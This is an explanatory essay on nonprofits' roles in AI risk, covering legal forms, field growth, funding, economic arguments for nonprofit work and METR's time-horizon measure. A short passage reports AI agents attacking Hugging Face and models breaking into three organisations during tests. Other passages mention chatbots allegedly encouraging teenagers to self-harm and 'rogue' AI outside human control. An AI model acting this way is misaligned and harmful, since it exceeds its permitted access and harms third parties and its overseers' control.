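# What nonprofit organisations can do about AI risk

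## What nonprofits are, and which of them work on AI risk

A nonprofit is an organisation that can charge fees, build up savings and pay its staff, but must put any profit towards its purpose rather than distribute it to owners or the people who control it. Somewhat over a hundred organisations, many of them nonprofits, now work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They measure how fast the technology is advancing, test AI systems for dangerous abilities, warn the public, arrange talks between companies and governments, and press legislators for rules. They cannot pass laws, and most do not build the strongest AI systems, so they rely on influencing what other people know, believe and decide.

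AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, and the harms vary widely in kind and size. Some already affect individuals, as when a benefits office or police force relies on a biased system and the person it wrongs has no way to appeal. For *AI and Democracy* (2026), Shevin, Born and Kirby interviewed 40 funders, researchers and advocates, who also worried about lost jobs, surveillance, deepfakes (convincing fabricated images or recordings) and six to eight firms' control of chips, data and computing power. The most severe harms would be catastrophes. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* lists biological weapons, cyber warfare and "rogue" AI systems that humans no longer control, with human extinction as the worst case.

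### Nonprofits, charities and their neighbours

The United States has over 1.5 million registered nonprofits, according to *Theories* (Mason, 2022), a chapter of a textbook on the sector. State law generally determines which organisations count as nonprofits. *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Chung, 2026), a guide from the US Congress's research service, distinguishes nonprofit status from tax exemption, a federal status with its own tests. A nonprofit that fails those tests pays income tax.

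Civil society is a wider term than "nonprofit" and covers the groups people form outside the state, business and the family, including charities, unions, campaigns and associations. Neighbours who organise against a data centre are part of civil society even if they never register as an organisation.

A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as charitable. In the United States, such purposes include relief of the poor, the advancement of education or science, the defence of civil rights and "lessening the burdens of government". Research on AI safety fits most easily under science or education. A campaign group is defined by its activity rather than its legal form, so it may be a charity, another kind of nonprofit or an informal group of volunteers.

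In American law, a private foundation typically gets its money from one or a few donors and makes grants to other organisations instead of doing charitable work itself. Because so few people control the money, Congress regulates private foundations more tightly than other charities. It imposes penalty taxes on those that give away too little of their income or invest in ways that endanger their charitable purpose.

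Trade associations are usually nonprofits too. Some have professionals as members, as the American Medical Association does. Others consist of companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models). Nonprofit status restricts where an organisation's profits may go, but it does not determine whose interests the organisation serves.

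American advocates also talk of "c3s" and "c4s", after two paragraphs of section 501(c) of the federal tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity, and its donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, lobbying, meaning attempts to influence legislation, may form "no substantial part" of the charity's activities, and it may not campaign for or against any candidate for office. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has much more freedom to lobby and campaign, but donors generally can't deduct gifts to it. A group that wants both advantages commonly founds one of each. The pair must disclose the link to the tax authorities, and Chung points out that a c4 which spends its sister charity's resources on election work can put tax exemption at risk.

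Other countries have different legal categories for nonprofits. Germany, for instance, has the gGmbH, a limited company with charitable aims. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists one in Berlin, the Global Technology Risk Foundation, among the funders of AI safety.

### From one institute to a field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for AI, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff later came to think that such a system could seriously harm humans or even drive them extinct, and from 2005, according to Campos and Schiff, the institute worked on countering that danger. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

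The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival, including AI. Campos and Schiff date it to 2003, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the more usual date of 2005. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew on a decade of exchanges between the two institutes and made their worries much better known.

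Both relied at first on a few private donors, and the circle was small. MIRI, the first nonprofit to work on the dangers of AGI, also helped DeepMind, the first company with the declared mission of building AGI, to find funding. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

During the 2010s universities and donors added more groups: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. Much of the energy, and later the money, came from effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and asks people to choose their donations and careers by evidence and calculation. Many of its members also read LessWrong, a blog built around Yudkowsky's writings. Campos and Schiff report the complaint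 that the field became a "near-monoculture" as a result. They add that only a minority at the two founding institutes had a background in technical AI research.

The field grew quickly from late 2022, when chatbots introduced generative AI to the general public. McAleese's tables list about thirty technical groups and about twenty non-technical ones that date from 2023 or later. They include METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and the campaigns Pause AI and ControlAI. Governments set up their own bodies in the same years, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the two pioneers, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. The tables list the other, MIRI, as a research group until 2024 and as an advocacy group from then on.

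### The groups concerned with rights, bias and work

Another movement was growing at the same time out of computing ethics, law and the social sciences. Its members worried about biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and job losses, and asked who holds power over AI systems and who can contest their decisions. The AI Now Institute dates from 2017 and the Ada Lovelace Institute from 2018. Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute, TechTonic Justice and the Brennan Center for Justice, an older legal organisation, work in the same field. Shevin and colleagues interviewed people from these four organisations.

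On one measure, this movement made more progress, and made it sooner. Campos and Schiff observe that government papers on AI strategy very commonly include long sections on ethics, which is unusual success for a new area of technology policy. The two movements share several aims, such as independent auditing, but disagree about which harms deserve attention first. They also overlap. A 2026 census of AI *safety* organisations found, to its compiler's surprise, the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of people whose mental health collapsed during long use of chatbots.

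### What they do all day

Most of the organisations in McAleese's technical list do laboratory research on making language models behave as intended, understanding what happens inside them, or keeping them secure. Others train people new to the field. These technical organisations are the largest part of the field by headcount, and they reach the public and politicians only indirectly. The remaining organisations are easier to sort by the effect they aim to have on others.

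Some nonprofits measure AI progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, gathers data on the growth of AI and makes forecasts, while METR estimates how long a task an AI system can complete without help. METR also checks AI companies by examining frontier developers' models. Some groups that check companies are very small. In 2025, AI Lab Watch, which follows the conduct of AI companies, had a staff of one, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report a danger, had five.

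Pause AI and ControlAI exist mainly to warn people about AI risk, and MIRI, which has always been a charity, has joined them. Advocates in the narrower sense argue for particular decisions by officials and legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit founded by a former congressman, has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year, according to an estimate in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026). That document is a contractor's notes from the 2026 census commissioned by MATS, a training programme for researchers.

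Convening means bringing together parties who would not otherwise meet, on the host's terms. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, does this in the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association does something similar for Chinese institutes, which it represents abroad, but its legal status is less clear. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes it as a network with no staff, almost no budget and the apparent support of the Chinese government, so it may not be a nonprofit under a strict definition.

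Finally, funders pay for the others, and they also take several legal forms. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation is a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation.

An organisation's legal form can also change, so its name or reputation is a poor guide to its present status. Ought began as a 501(c)(3) charity doing research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In September 2023 it spun off a company, Elicit, which bought Ought's intellectual property and took on most of its staff. Early in 2025 investors valued Elicit at $100 million. OpenAI, a more famous example, also began as a nonprofit and later created a company, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now holds a large stake.

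### How many people, and how much money

McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. His figure for 2022 was 400. The count covers 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, with at least five appearing on both lists.

He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Readers objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low, and one inferred from his past revisions that he might be missing a third to a half of the field. His growth rates, between 21% and 30% a year, are even less reliable. He calculated them as if every organisation had had its 2025 headcount since its founding, which overstates headcount in the early years and so understates growth.

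The larger difficulty for anyone interested in nonprofits is whom the list counts. Its entries add up to about 110 people at four AI companies and about 136 at government bodies such as the European AI Office. Together they make up more than a fifth of the 1,100 total, which also includes staff at start-ups like Goodfire. The list includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute but leaves out most of the rights and labour movement, such as Data & Society and the Brennan Center. It gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten staff, where the MATS contractor found none. Several hundred people seems a reasonable estimate for nonprofits concerned with the more extreme risks. Nobody appears to have a comparable estimate for the rights and labour movement.

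The newer census may improve on this, and its compiler expected MATS to publish the results later in 2026. The notes in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* show why counts will remain imprecise. The same person may hold posts at four organisations, contractors aren't listed anywhere, and some groups give only a tenth or a quarter of their effort to AI. Many others are only a website that somebody built in a weekend and then abandoned. Counts also go out of date quickly. For example, BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field and makes grants, grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months of 2026.

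Funding is growing faster than staff. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, keeps a digest of AI safety funders. Its entries add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The 2025 figure is more reliable because most of it comes from a published list of grants, though some money is counted twice when one funder passes it to another. The 2026 figure is mostly planned giving. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, said it was allocating to catastrophic risks, a category that can cover more than AI. Another $250 million is expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026.

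Universities, individuals and some companies receive part of each sum, so neither is the income of nonprofits alone. The digest also does not cover the foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, whose staff Shevin and colleagues interviewed about AI and democracy.

The money is also distributed very unevenly. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, when McAleese put its staff at 15. Manifund, by contrast, moved about $7 million to some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

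Nonprofits have five roles in dealing with AI risk, not counting laboratory research and training, or funding, which supports the other work. They help the public understand what is happening, drawing much of their material from measurement. They also warn people and ask them to act, bring people together, check AI companies from outside, and advocate in legislatures, elections and courts.

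## Why companies and governments leave part of the work undone

The usual argument for nonprofit work on AI risk is that companies and governments leave some of it undone, even though companies build the most capable AI systems and governments can regulate them. On this view, companies produce too little of the knowledge that makes AI safer because much of it is a public good, and a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Governments could correct both problems but tend to act late, and nonprofits can do some of the work that remains. Economists first developed this kind of reasoning for things like lighthouses, hospitals and clean air, and it only partly fits AI.

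### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that many people can use at once and from which nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to develop a method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users. Once it publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. If the method is worth $6 million to the company and $50 million to everyone else, the company will not pay for the research, although the world would gain a net $46 million from it. Keeping the method secret would not help much, because other developers' models would remain as deceptive as before.

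*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI developers, gives two reasons why safety research is likely to be left partly undone. The research benefits people who did not pay for it, and most of its cost comes at the start, before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Both reasons apply most strongly to exploratory research, though the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this research AI safety will need. It recommends public grants and, less conventionally, a law requiring AI companies to buy insurance. If the companies jointly owned the insurer, they would in effect have to share the cost of safety research, and no charity would need to be involved.

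Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people, which economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. A company has least reason to prevent such harm when it is spread thinly across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

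Much safety work, however, is an ordinary private good. A chatbot that insults customers or invents court cases sells badly, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one firm provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit. The model provider might invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy considered the risks of toxic output, malicious use and misinformation. Customers notice some of these but are less likely to notice a small chance of catastrophe.

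There is little direct evidence on how much companies underinvest, if they do. The previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relied instead on economic principles and research on other industries. Frontier developers do employ safety researchers, as McAleese's count showed. The economic argument gives good reason to expect a shortage of basic research and of protection for third parties, but it does not show how large the shortage is.

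### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

Safety also takes time, and a developer that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers to a competitor. The 2025 safety report warned that this competition may make it hard for developers to commit to strict standards on their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds that even managers who want to put safety first may face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. OpenAI foresaw this problem in its Charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

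Sceptics reply that developers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, so if they were rational and well informed they would have no reason to race towards one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) tests this reply with a mathematical model of two firms. In the model, the level of capability the world can handle safely rises at a fixed pace, more slowly than the firms can advance. Once the leading firm passes that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leader has advanced, so a firm that holds back while its rival goes ahead loses its position without reducing the danger.

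When both firms start at the safe limit, and under a condition on how they discount future profits, the model has only one equilibrium, in which both race forever. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning at any point.) Faster safety research does not necessarily help. In a version of the model where risk rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The model shows that two firms can rationally race towards a disaster that would ruin them both. It does not prove that every race is inevitable, because the results depend on where the firms start and how patient they are.

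Mistaken estimates make matters worse. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes a "winner's curse" in which, other things being equal, the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy. For example, five companies might put the chance of disaster at 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, and each might be willing to release its system only if it thought the chance was below 3 per cent. Four would hold back, but that would not stop the company with the 1 per cent estimate from releasing its system.

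Developers may take risks because of their incentives or because they misjudge the danger. A tax or a fine changes incentives, but if developers misjudge the danger, better measurements and forecasts may do more good. Nonprofits can produce those without any legal power.

Lawsuits and bad publicity also restrain companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes suits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. According to the paper, companies have tended to respond to harm with only minimal changes. Liability works best when a particular victim can trace an injury to a particular product. No company can pay out more than it owns, and a court cannot compensate anyone for human extinction.

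Companies' actions in 2026 give some support to each side. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is what one would expect if race pressure is real.

That summer, however, two rivals voluntarily stopped some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

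Companies do sometimes slow down without a government order. Both pauses were partial and followed embarrassing incidents that people could trace to the company, so they are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a danger that had not yet hurt anyone while a rival was close behind. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Whether talks between rivals can achieve this depends partly on who hosts them and on what terms.

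### Why the typical voter may leave a good study unfunded

Governments are the standard remedy for both problems. They can tax everyone to pay for a public good, and they can pass a law that slows every company at once, so that no company falls behind by slowing down alone. Yet voluntary organisations have provided public goods for centuries, which is puzzling if governments can do it better.

*Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (Weisbrod 1972, final version 1975) explains why governments leave some demand for public goods unmet. People want different amounts of a public good, but a government cannot charge each person according to the benefit they receive, because it doesn't know the benefit and people would understate it to lower their tax. Some citizens therefore pay for more than they want, and others get less than they would gladly pay for.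 If a majority decides, the outcome suits the median voter, who is in the middle when we rank everyone by how much of the good they want.

Weisbrod's example has seven voters who choose how much of a good to buy. In a simpler version, five voters decide whether to fund one safety study. The study costs 15, so each voter would pay 3 in tax.

| Voter | Value of the study to the voter | Tax | Gain or loss | Vote |
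|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ann | 0 | 3 | −3 | No |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | −2 | No |
| Carol | 2 | 3 | −1 | No |
| David | 20 | 3 | +17 | Yes |
| Emma | 27 | 3 | +24 | Yes |
| **Total** | **50** | **15** | **+35** | **3 to 2 against** |

The voters reject the study even though it is worth more than three times its cost. Weisbrod called this sort of result government failure, by analogy with market failure. A tax of 30 per cent of each person's benefit would raise exactly 15 and leave nobody worse off, but other voters as well as Ann, Ben and Carol would then have a reason to claim that they value the study at zero.

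David and Emma can still pay for the study themselves. If he gives 7 and she gives 8, he gains 13 and she gains 19, while Ben and Carol benefit for free. Their arrangement is a nonprofit in miniature. But each of them would gain more if the other paid the whole 15. Two people can probably agree on a split, but if the same total value were spread over 47 people who each valued the study at 1, every one of them would be tempted to let the others pay. This may help explain why MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute relied at first on a few private donors.

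Weisbrod considered other options for people in David and Emma's position. They could move to a place with different policies, set up a smaller unit of government, or buy a private substitute, as a ship's owner can buy radar instead of relying on a lighthouse. But buyers choose private substitutes for their own benefit, with little regard for anyone else's. A bank that buys software to detect deepfakes protects itself from fraud but doesn't help a politician impersonated in a deepfake.

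The voters might also agree to pay part of the cost. Suppose that David and Emma will go ahead only if the state contributes 4, or 0.8 per voter. Ben and Carol now gain from voting yes, and the subsidy passes by four to one. Weisbrod used this reasoning to explain why a majority might support tax deductions for gifts to charity. But Ben and Carol will vote for the subsidy only if they believe that David and Emma would not pay for the study without it.

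Nonprofits can often be expected to provide a new public good before governments do, because a minority usually wants it before the majority does. Weisbrod found some support for this in sixteenth-century England, where private philanthropy paid for schools, hospitals, bridges and fire-fighting equipment. The history of AI also fits, since MIRI was working to reduce the dangers of advanced AI well over a decade before governments set up bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

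The example of the five voters also suggests why some nonprofits campaign instead of doing research. If Carol comes to value the study at 4, the vote goes three to two in favour and everyone pays, so David and Emma might spend their money on persuading her.

Boettke and Prychitko raise a serious objection to this arithmetic in *Is an Independent Nonprofit Sector Prone to Failure?* They argue that nobody can know how much people would value goods they have never had the chance to buy, so Weisbrod cannot show that real nonprofits bring society closer to the best outcome. They are right about our example, where we have the figure of 50 only because we made it up. But David and Emma's study does not need to be the best possible use of resources to be worth doing, because they pay for it willingly and it leaves the others no worse off. That defence works well for research but much less well for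 advocacy, because Ann is worse off if David and Emma persuade the government to ban a product she enjoys.

### Other reasons for slow government

Weisbrod's voters reject the study because it would leave most of them worse off. But Shulman and Thornley think the typical American would gain from much more public spending on catastrophic risks, even if future generations are given no weight.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which it expects to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The paper assumes that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Given a world population below nine billion, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest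 figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if all of it came only after ten years and were discounted by 7 per cent a year, it would be worth $646 billion. About four-fifths of that would go to Americans already alive.

The calculation depends on very uncertain numbers, especially the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive. It also covers the whole package, of which AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion. Still, if the numbers are even roughly right, the median voter's preferences cannot be the main reason governments underspend on these risks. Something else must prevent governments from doing what would benefit most of their citizens.

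Governments may leave some work undone because they lack the knowledge to do it. *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation* (Salamon and Toepler, 2015) notes that they often lack the talent to deal with complex problems. Before a government can act, somebody also has to gather information, rouse the public, persuade officials, draft a law, get it passed and set up a programme. A handful of people can start a nonprofit without taking any of these steps.

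Officials may also assume that someone else is dealing with the danger. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes meetings with policymakers in Washington who thought the companies had their systems under control. People in the industry, meanwhile, told the campaigners that regulation would fix things. These anecdotes come from people with a case to make and predate the alarms of 2026, but the two assumptions would be dangerous together.

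Lobbying is another likely cause. A strict rule might cost each of a few large companies hundreds of millions of dollars, while its benefits would be spread across a whole population. Each company therefore has good reason to hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, while hardly any citizen has reason to hire one to support it. AI companies are therefore likely to lobby heavily, though this doesn't show how often they succeed.

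A new government can also undo its predecessor's safety measures. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that cooperation on AI safety may take decades, while political systems work on much shorter timescales. Governments also face race pressure, since a country that restrains its AI industry may fear that others will not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a trade-off between safety measures and domestic progress in AI.

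The European Union is the clearest counterexample to the claim that governments leave frontier AI developers alone. It passed its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models by demanding information from developers, evaluating their models and fining them. These powers took effect less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, without a catastrophe to prompt them. The Commission has held them only briefly, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them. Nonprofits have more to do in places where public action has been late or easily reversed.

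### What nonprofits lack

The fact that companies and governments leave work undone does not show that nonprofits can do it. Lester Salamon, an American political scientist, argued that voluntary organisations have weaknesses of their own. He called these weaknesses voluntary failure, and he and Toepler list four of them.

**Insufficiency** means that voluntary organisations cannot raise enough money, or raise it reliably enough, for the problem they face. AI Lab Watch, which tracked the conduct of some of the world's richest companies, had a staff of one. Nonprofits also cannot sell shares, because they may not distribute profits. Ought could not have offered investors a stake in its research, but Elicit, the company it spun off, could. The field as a whole is no longer poor. Manifund's total for 2026 is nearly twice the most that Shulman and Thornley would have the US government spend on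 AI safety and governance, which is $1 billion a year. But much of that total is one funder's planned giving, some of which may not be for AI, so the money is less dependable than its size suggests.

**Particularism** is the tendency to serve some groups or places and neglect others. The "near-monoculture" that Campos and Schiff describe is an example. Donors from effective altruism were unlikely to think first of someone who lost their benefits because of a faulty algorithm. A narrow focus can help a single organisation's staff become expert, but it becomes a failure when many organisations share the same focus and nobody covers the rest.

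**Paternalism** means people receive help as a gift rather than as a right. An employee who wants to report a danger at an AI company can ask the AI Whistleblower Initiative for support, but its five staff have to decide whom they can help. A law that protected whistleblowers would give every such employee a claim they could take to court.

**Amateurism** is a lack of professional skill, especially in groups that depend on volunteers. The abandoned weekend websites in the MATS census are an extreme case. The criticism is much less convincing for METR or Apollo Research, which test frontier models professionally.

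Salamon and Toepler observe that government is strong where nonprofits are weak. It can tax people who would otherwise let others pay, serve citizens donors overlook, create legal rights and set professional standards. They conclude that the two should work together, with nonprofits often starting the work and government funding it on a larger scale.

This is a useful list of weaknesses but not a well-tested theory. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of Voluntary Failure Theory* screened 3,112 publications and kept 58. Only 24 of these were empirical studies that actively used the theory, and the largest group of those simply described failures the researchers had found, for example in a network of food pantries. Cheng, Deng and colleagues, who wrote the review, also warn that the theory may not apply where nonprofits mainly advocate. Salamon had services such as health and welfare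 in mind, and a ministry that pays a charity to run a clinic may be less willing to fund one that criticises its AI policy.

Nonprofits that succeed can also weaken the case for public action. Weisbrod noted that when one sector supplies a public good, demand for it falls in the others. If donors pay for independent tests of AI models, a finance minister may ask why taxpayers should.

### Filling gaps, partnership and opposition

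Dennis Young, another scholar of the sector, distinguished three kinds of relationship between nonprofits and governments (summarised in Appe and Layton, 2016, *Government and the Nonprofit Sector in Latin America*). In a *supplementary* relationship, nonprofits fill gaps, as David and Emma do. In a *complementary* one, they are partners, and the government often pays nonprofits to deliver a public service, as Salamon recommended. In an *adversarial* one, nonprofits press the government to change its policy or account for its actions, and the government may try to regulate them.

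Young expected gap-filling to grow when the private economy is booming and government is slow to respond. The AI safety field began much like this, with technology investors such as Peter Thiel giving money while governments paid little attention. Young also expected partnership to grow in times that call for national unity, and opposition to grow during political turmoil or when officials begin to worry that private groups have too much influence. That worry is relevant to AI safety because the field relies on a few very rich donors.

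All three relations can exist at once, even for the same organisation. In the same month, a research institute might publish forecasts that a ministry does not produce, advise that ministry under contract and criticise its draft law. The relations also change over time. In Ecuador, according to Appe and Layton, nonprofits mostly filled gaps in the 1980s, then moved into opposition and helped bring down three presidents. A later government responded with strict registration rules.

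Appe and Layton add co-optation to Young's scheme, a relation in which a government turns a nonprofit into a tool for its own political ends. From outside, this can look like partnership. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appears to have the Chinese government's support, could be an example of either, and a foreign researcher would find it hard to tell which.

### What each sector can do

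Except for Henry Hansmann's theory of contract failure, which concerns trust, the economic theories treat nonprofits mainly as an extra source of money or services. For AI risk, money is probably not the most important difference between the sectors. Nonprofits cannot compel anyone, and they rarely see what happens inside a frontier developer unless someone lets them in. But they have no product to sell and no election to win, which leaves them freer to criticise and sometimes makes them more acceptable as hosts. The table shows what is typical, and every row has exceptions.

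| Power | Governments | Companies | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel others | Strong: laws, taxes and fines | Limited to contracts with staff, suppliers and customers | None, though they can go to court or petition officials |
| Spend money | Very large sums, once politicians agree | Large sums, mostly where they expect a return | Whatever donors, customers and public grants provide |
| Build frontier AI | Possible, but most buy it from companies | Strong: they have the chips, data and engineers | Rare; most study systems that others have built |
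| See secret information | Can demand it where the law allows, and have intelligence services | Know their own systems well and their rivals' poorly | Depend on invitations, contracts and whistleblowers |
| Speak freely | Diplomacy and party politics constrain officials | Commercial interests and legal risk constrain staff | Fairly free, within limits set by donors, access agreements and charity law |
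| Host rivals | Can summon companies at home, but foreign rivals may distrust them | Difficult, because competitors distrust them and competition law limits what they may agree | Often well placed, if both sides accept them as neutral |

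## Helping the public understand what is happening in AI

Much of nonprofits' influence depends on what they can explain, and much about AI needs explaining. In a single week, one company may announce that its model has passed an obscure test while another company's chatbot invents court cases, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which matters more.

Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, used the word *sense-making* for what people do when they have to work out what is happening before they can act. His best-known example is the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 in Montana. A crew of firefighters expected to have a small fire under control by the next morning, and they held on to that idea for too long as the fire grew. When it had almost reached them, their foreman burnt a patch of grass and told them to lie down in it with him. The order made no sense to them, so they ran. The foreman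 survived, but thirteen men died.

Weick also observed that people usually accept a plausible account without requiring it to be accurate. They can make sense of events through a conspiracy theory, for example. *Public sense-making* therefore has the stricter aim of helping people form a shared and accurate picture of an unclear, changing situation.

Sense-making, or helping the public understand what is happening in AI, differs from advocacy, journalism and most research. Advocates have already decided what people should do and look for facts that support it. Journalists report what is new, often within hours, and seldom track one quantity for years. Most researchers write for other specialists, who already know why the question matters. The same organisation can do all four, so a practical test of sense-making is whether people who disagree about policy can use the result.

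Some nonprofits, such as METR and Epoch AI, already help the public understand AI by publishing measures of its progress. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who believes these measures point to very powerful AI quite soon. Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, responds with a chart that compares such measures with real work. Both are arguing about the same figures, though they disagree about what they mean.

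Nonprofits have four main instruments for this work: measures of progress, scenarios, surveys and forecasting panels, and records of incidents.

### How METR measures progress

METR's best-known product is a graph of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human professional. Kwa, West and colleagues designed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are hard to interpret. A minister can learn almost nothing from a score of 60 per cent on a coding test, but most people have some idea of what a professional can do in an afternoon.

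They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

METR measured most of these times by hiring skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on the tasks. The professionals made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person cannot distort much. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated one.

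Each AI model then tried each task about eight times as an agent, meaning it could use tools and take one step after another. Software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results against the logarithm of task length. We can write the curve as

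p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which makes the curve very flat. It predicts success on 72% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 43% at eight-hour tasks. From the same curve, one newspaper could report that AI now does half a day's skilled work, and another that nobody can rely on it for half an hour.

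The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though readers also tend to assume it is how long an AI system can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's tracker for new results. At a 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

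The horizon applies mainly to software and research tasks. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The trend matters more than any one model's figure. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and its o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the individual figures, because tasks that happen to be too easy raise every model's figure together. Even large errors in the figures would not change the forecast much. If every horizon were ten times too long, a given level would arrive about 23 months later than the graph implies, assuming the doubling time was right.

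### When the models outgrew the tasks

The individual figures became much less certain as models improved. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in the note on limits that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, to 320 minutes, but its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Progress looked faster largely because METR had changed the tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

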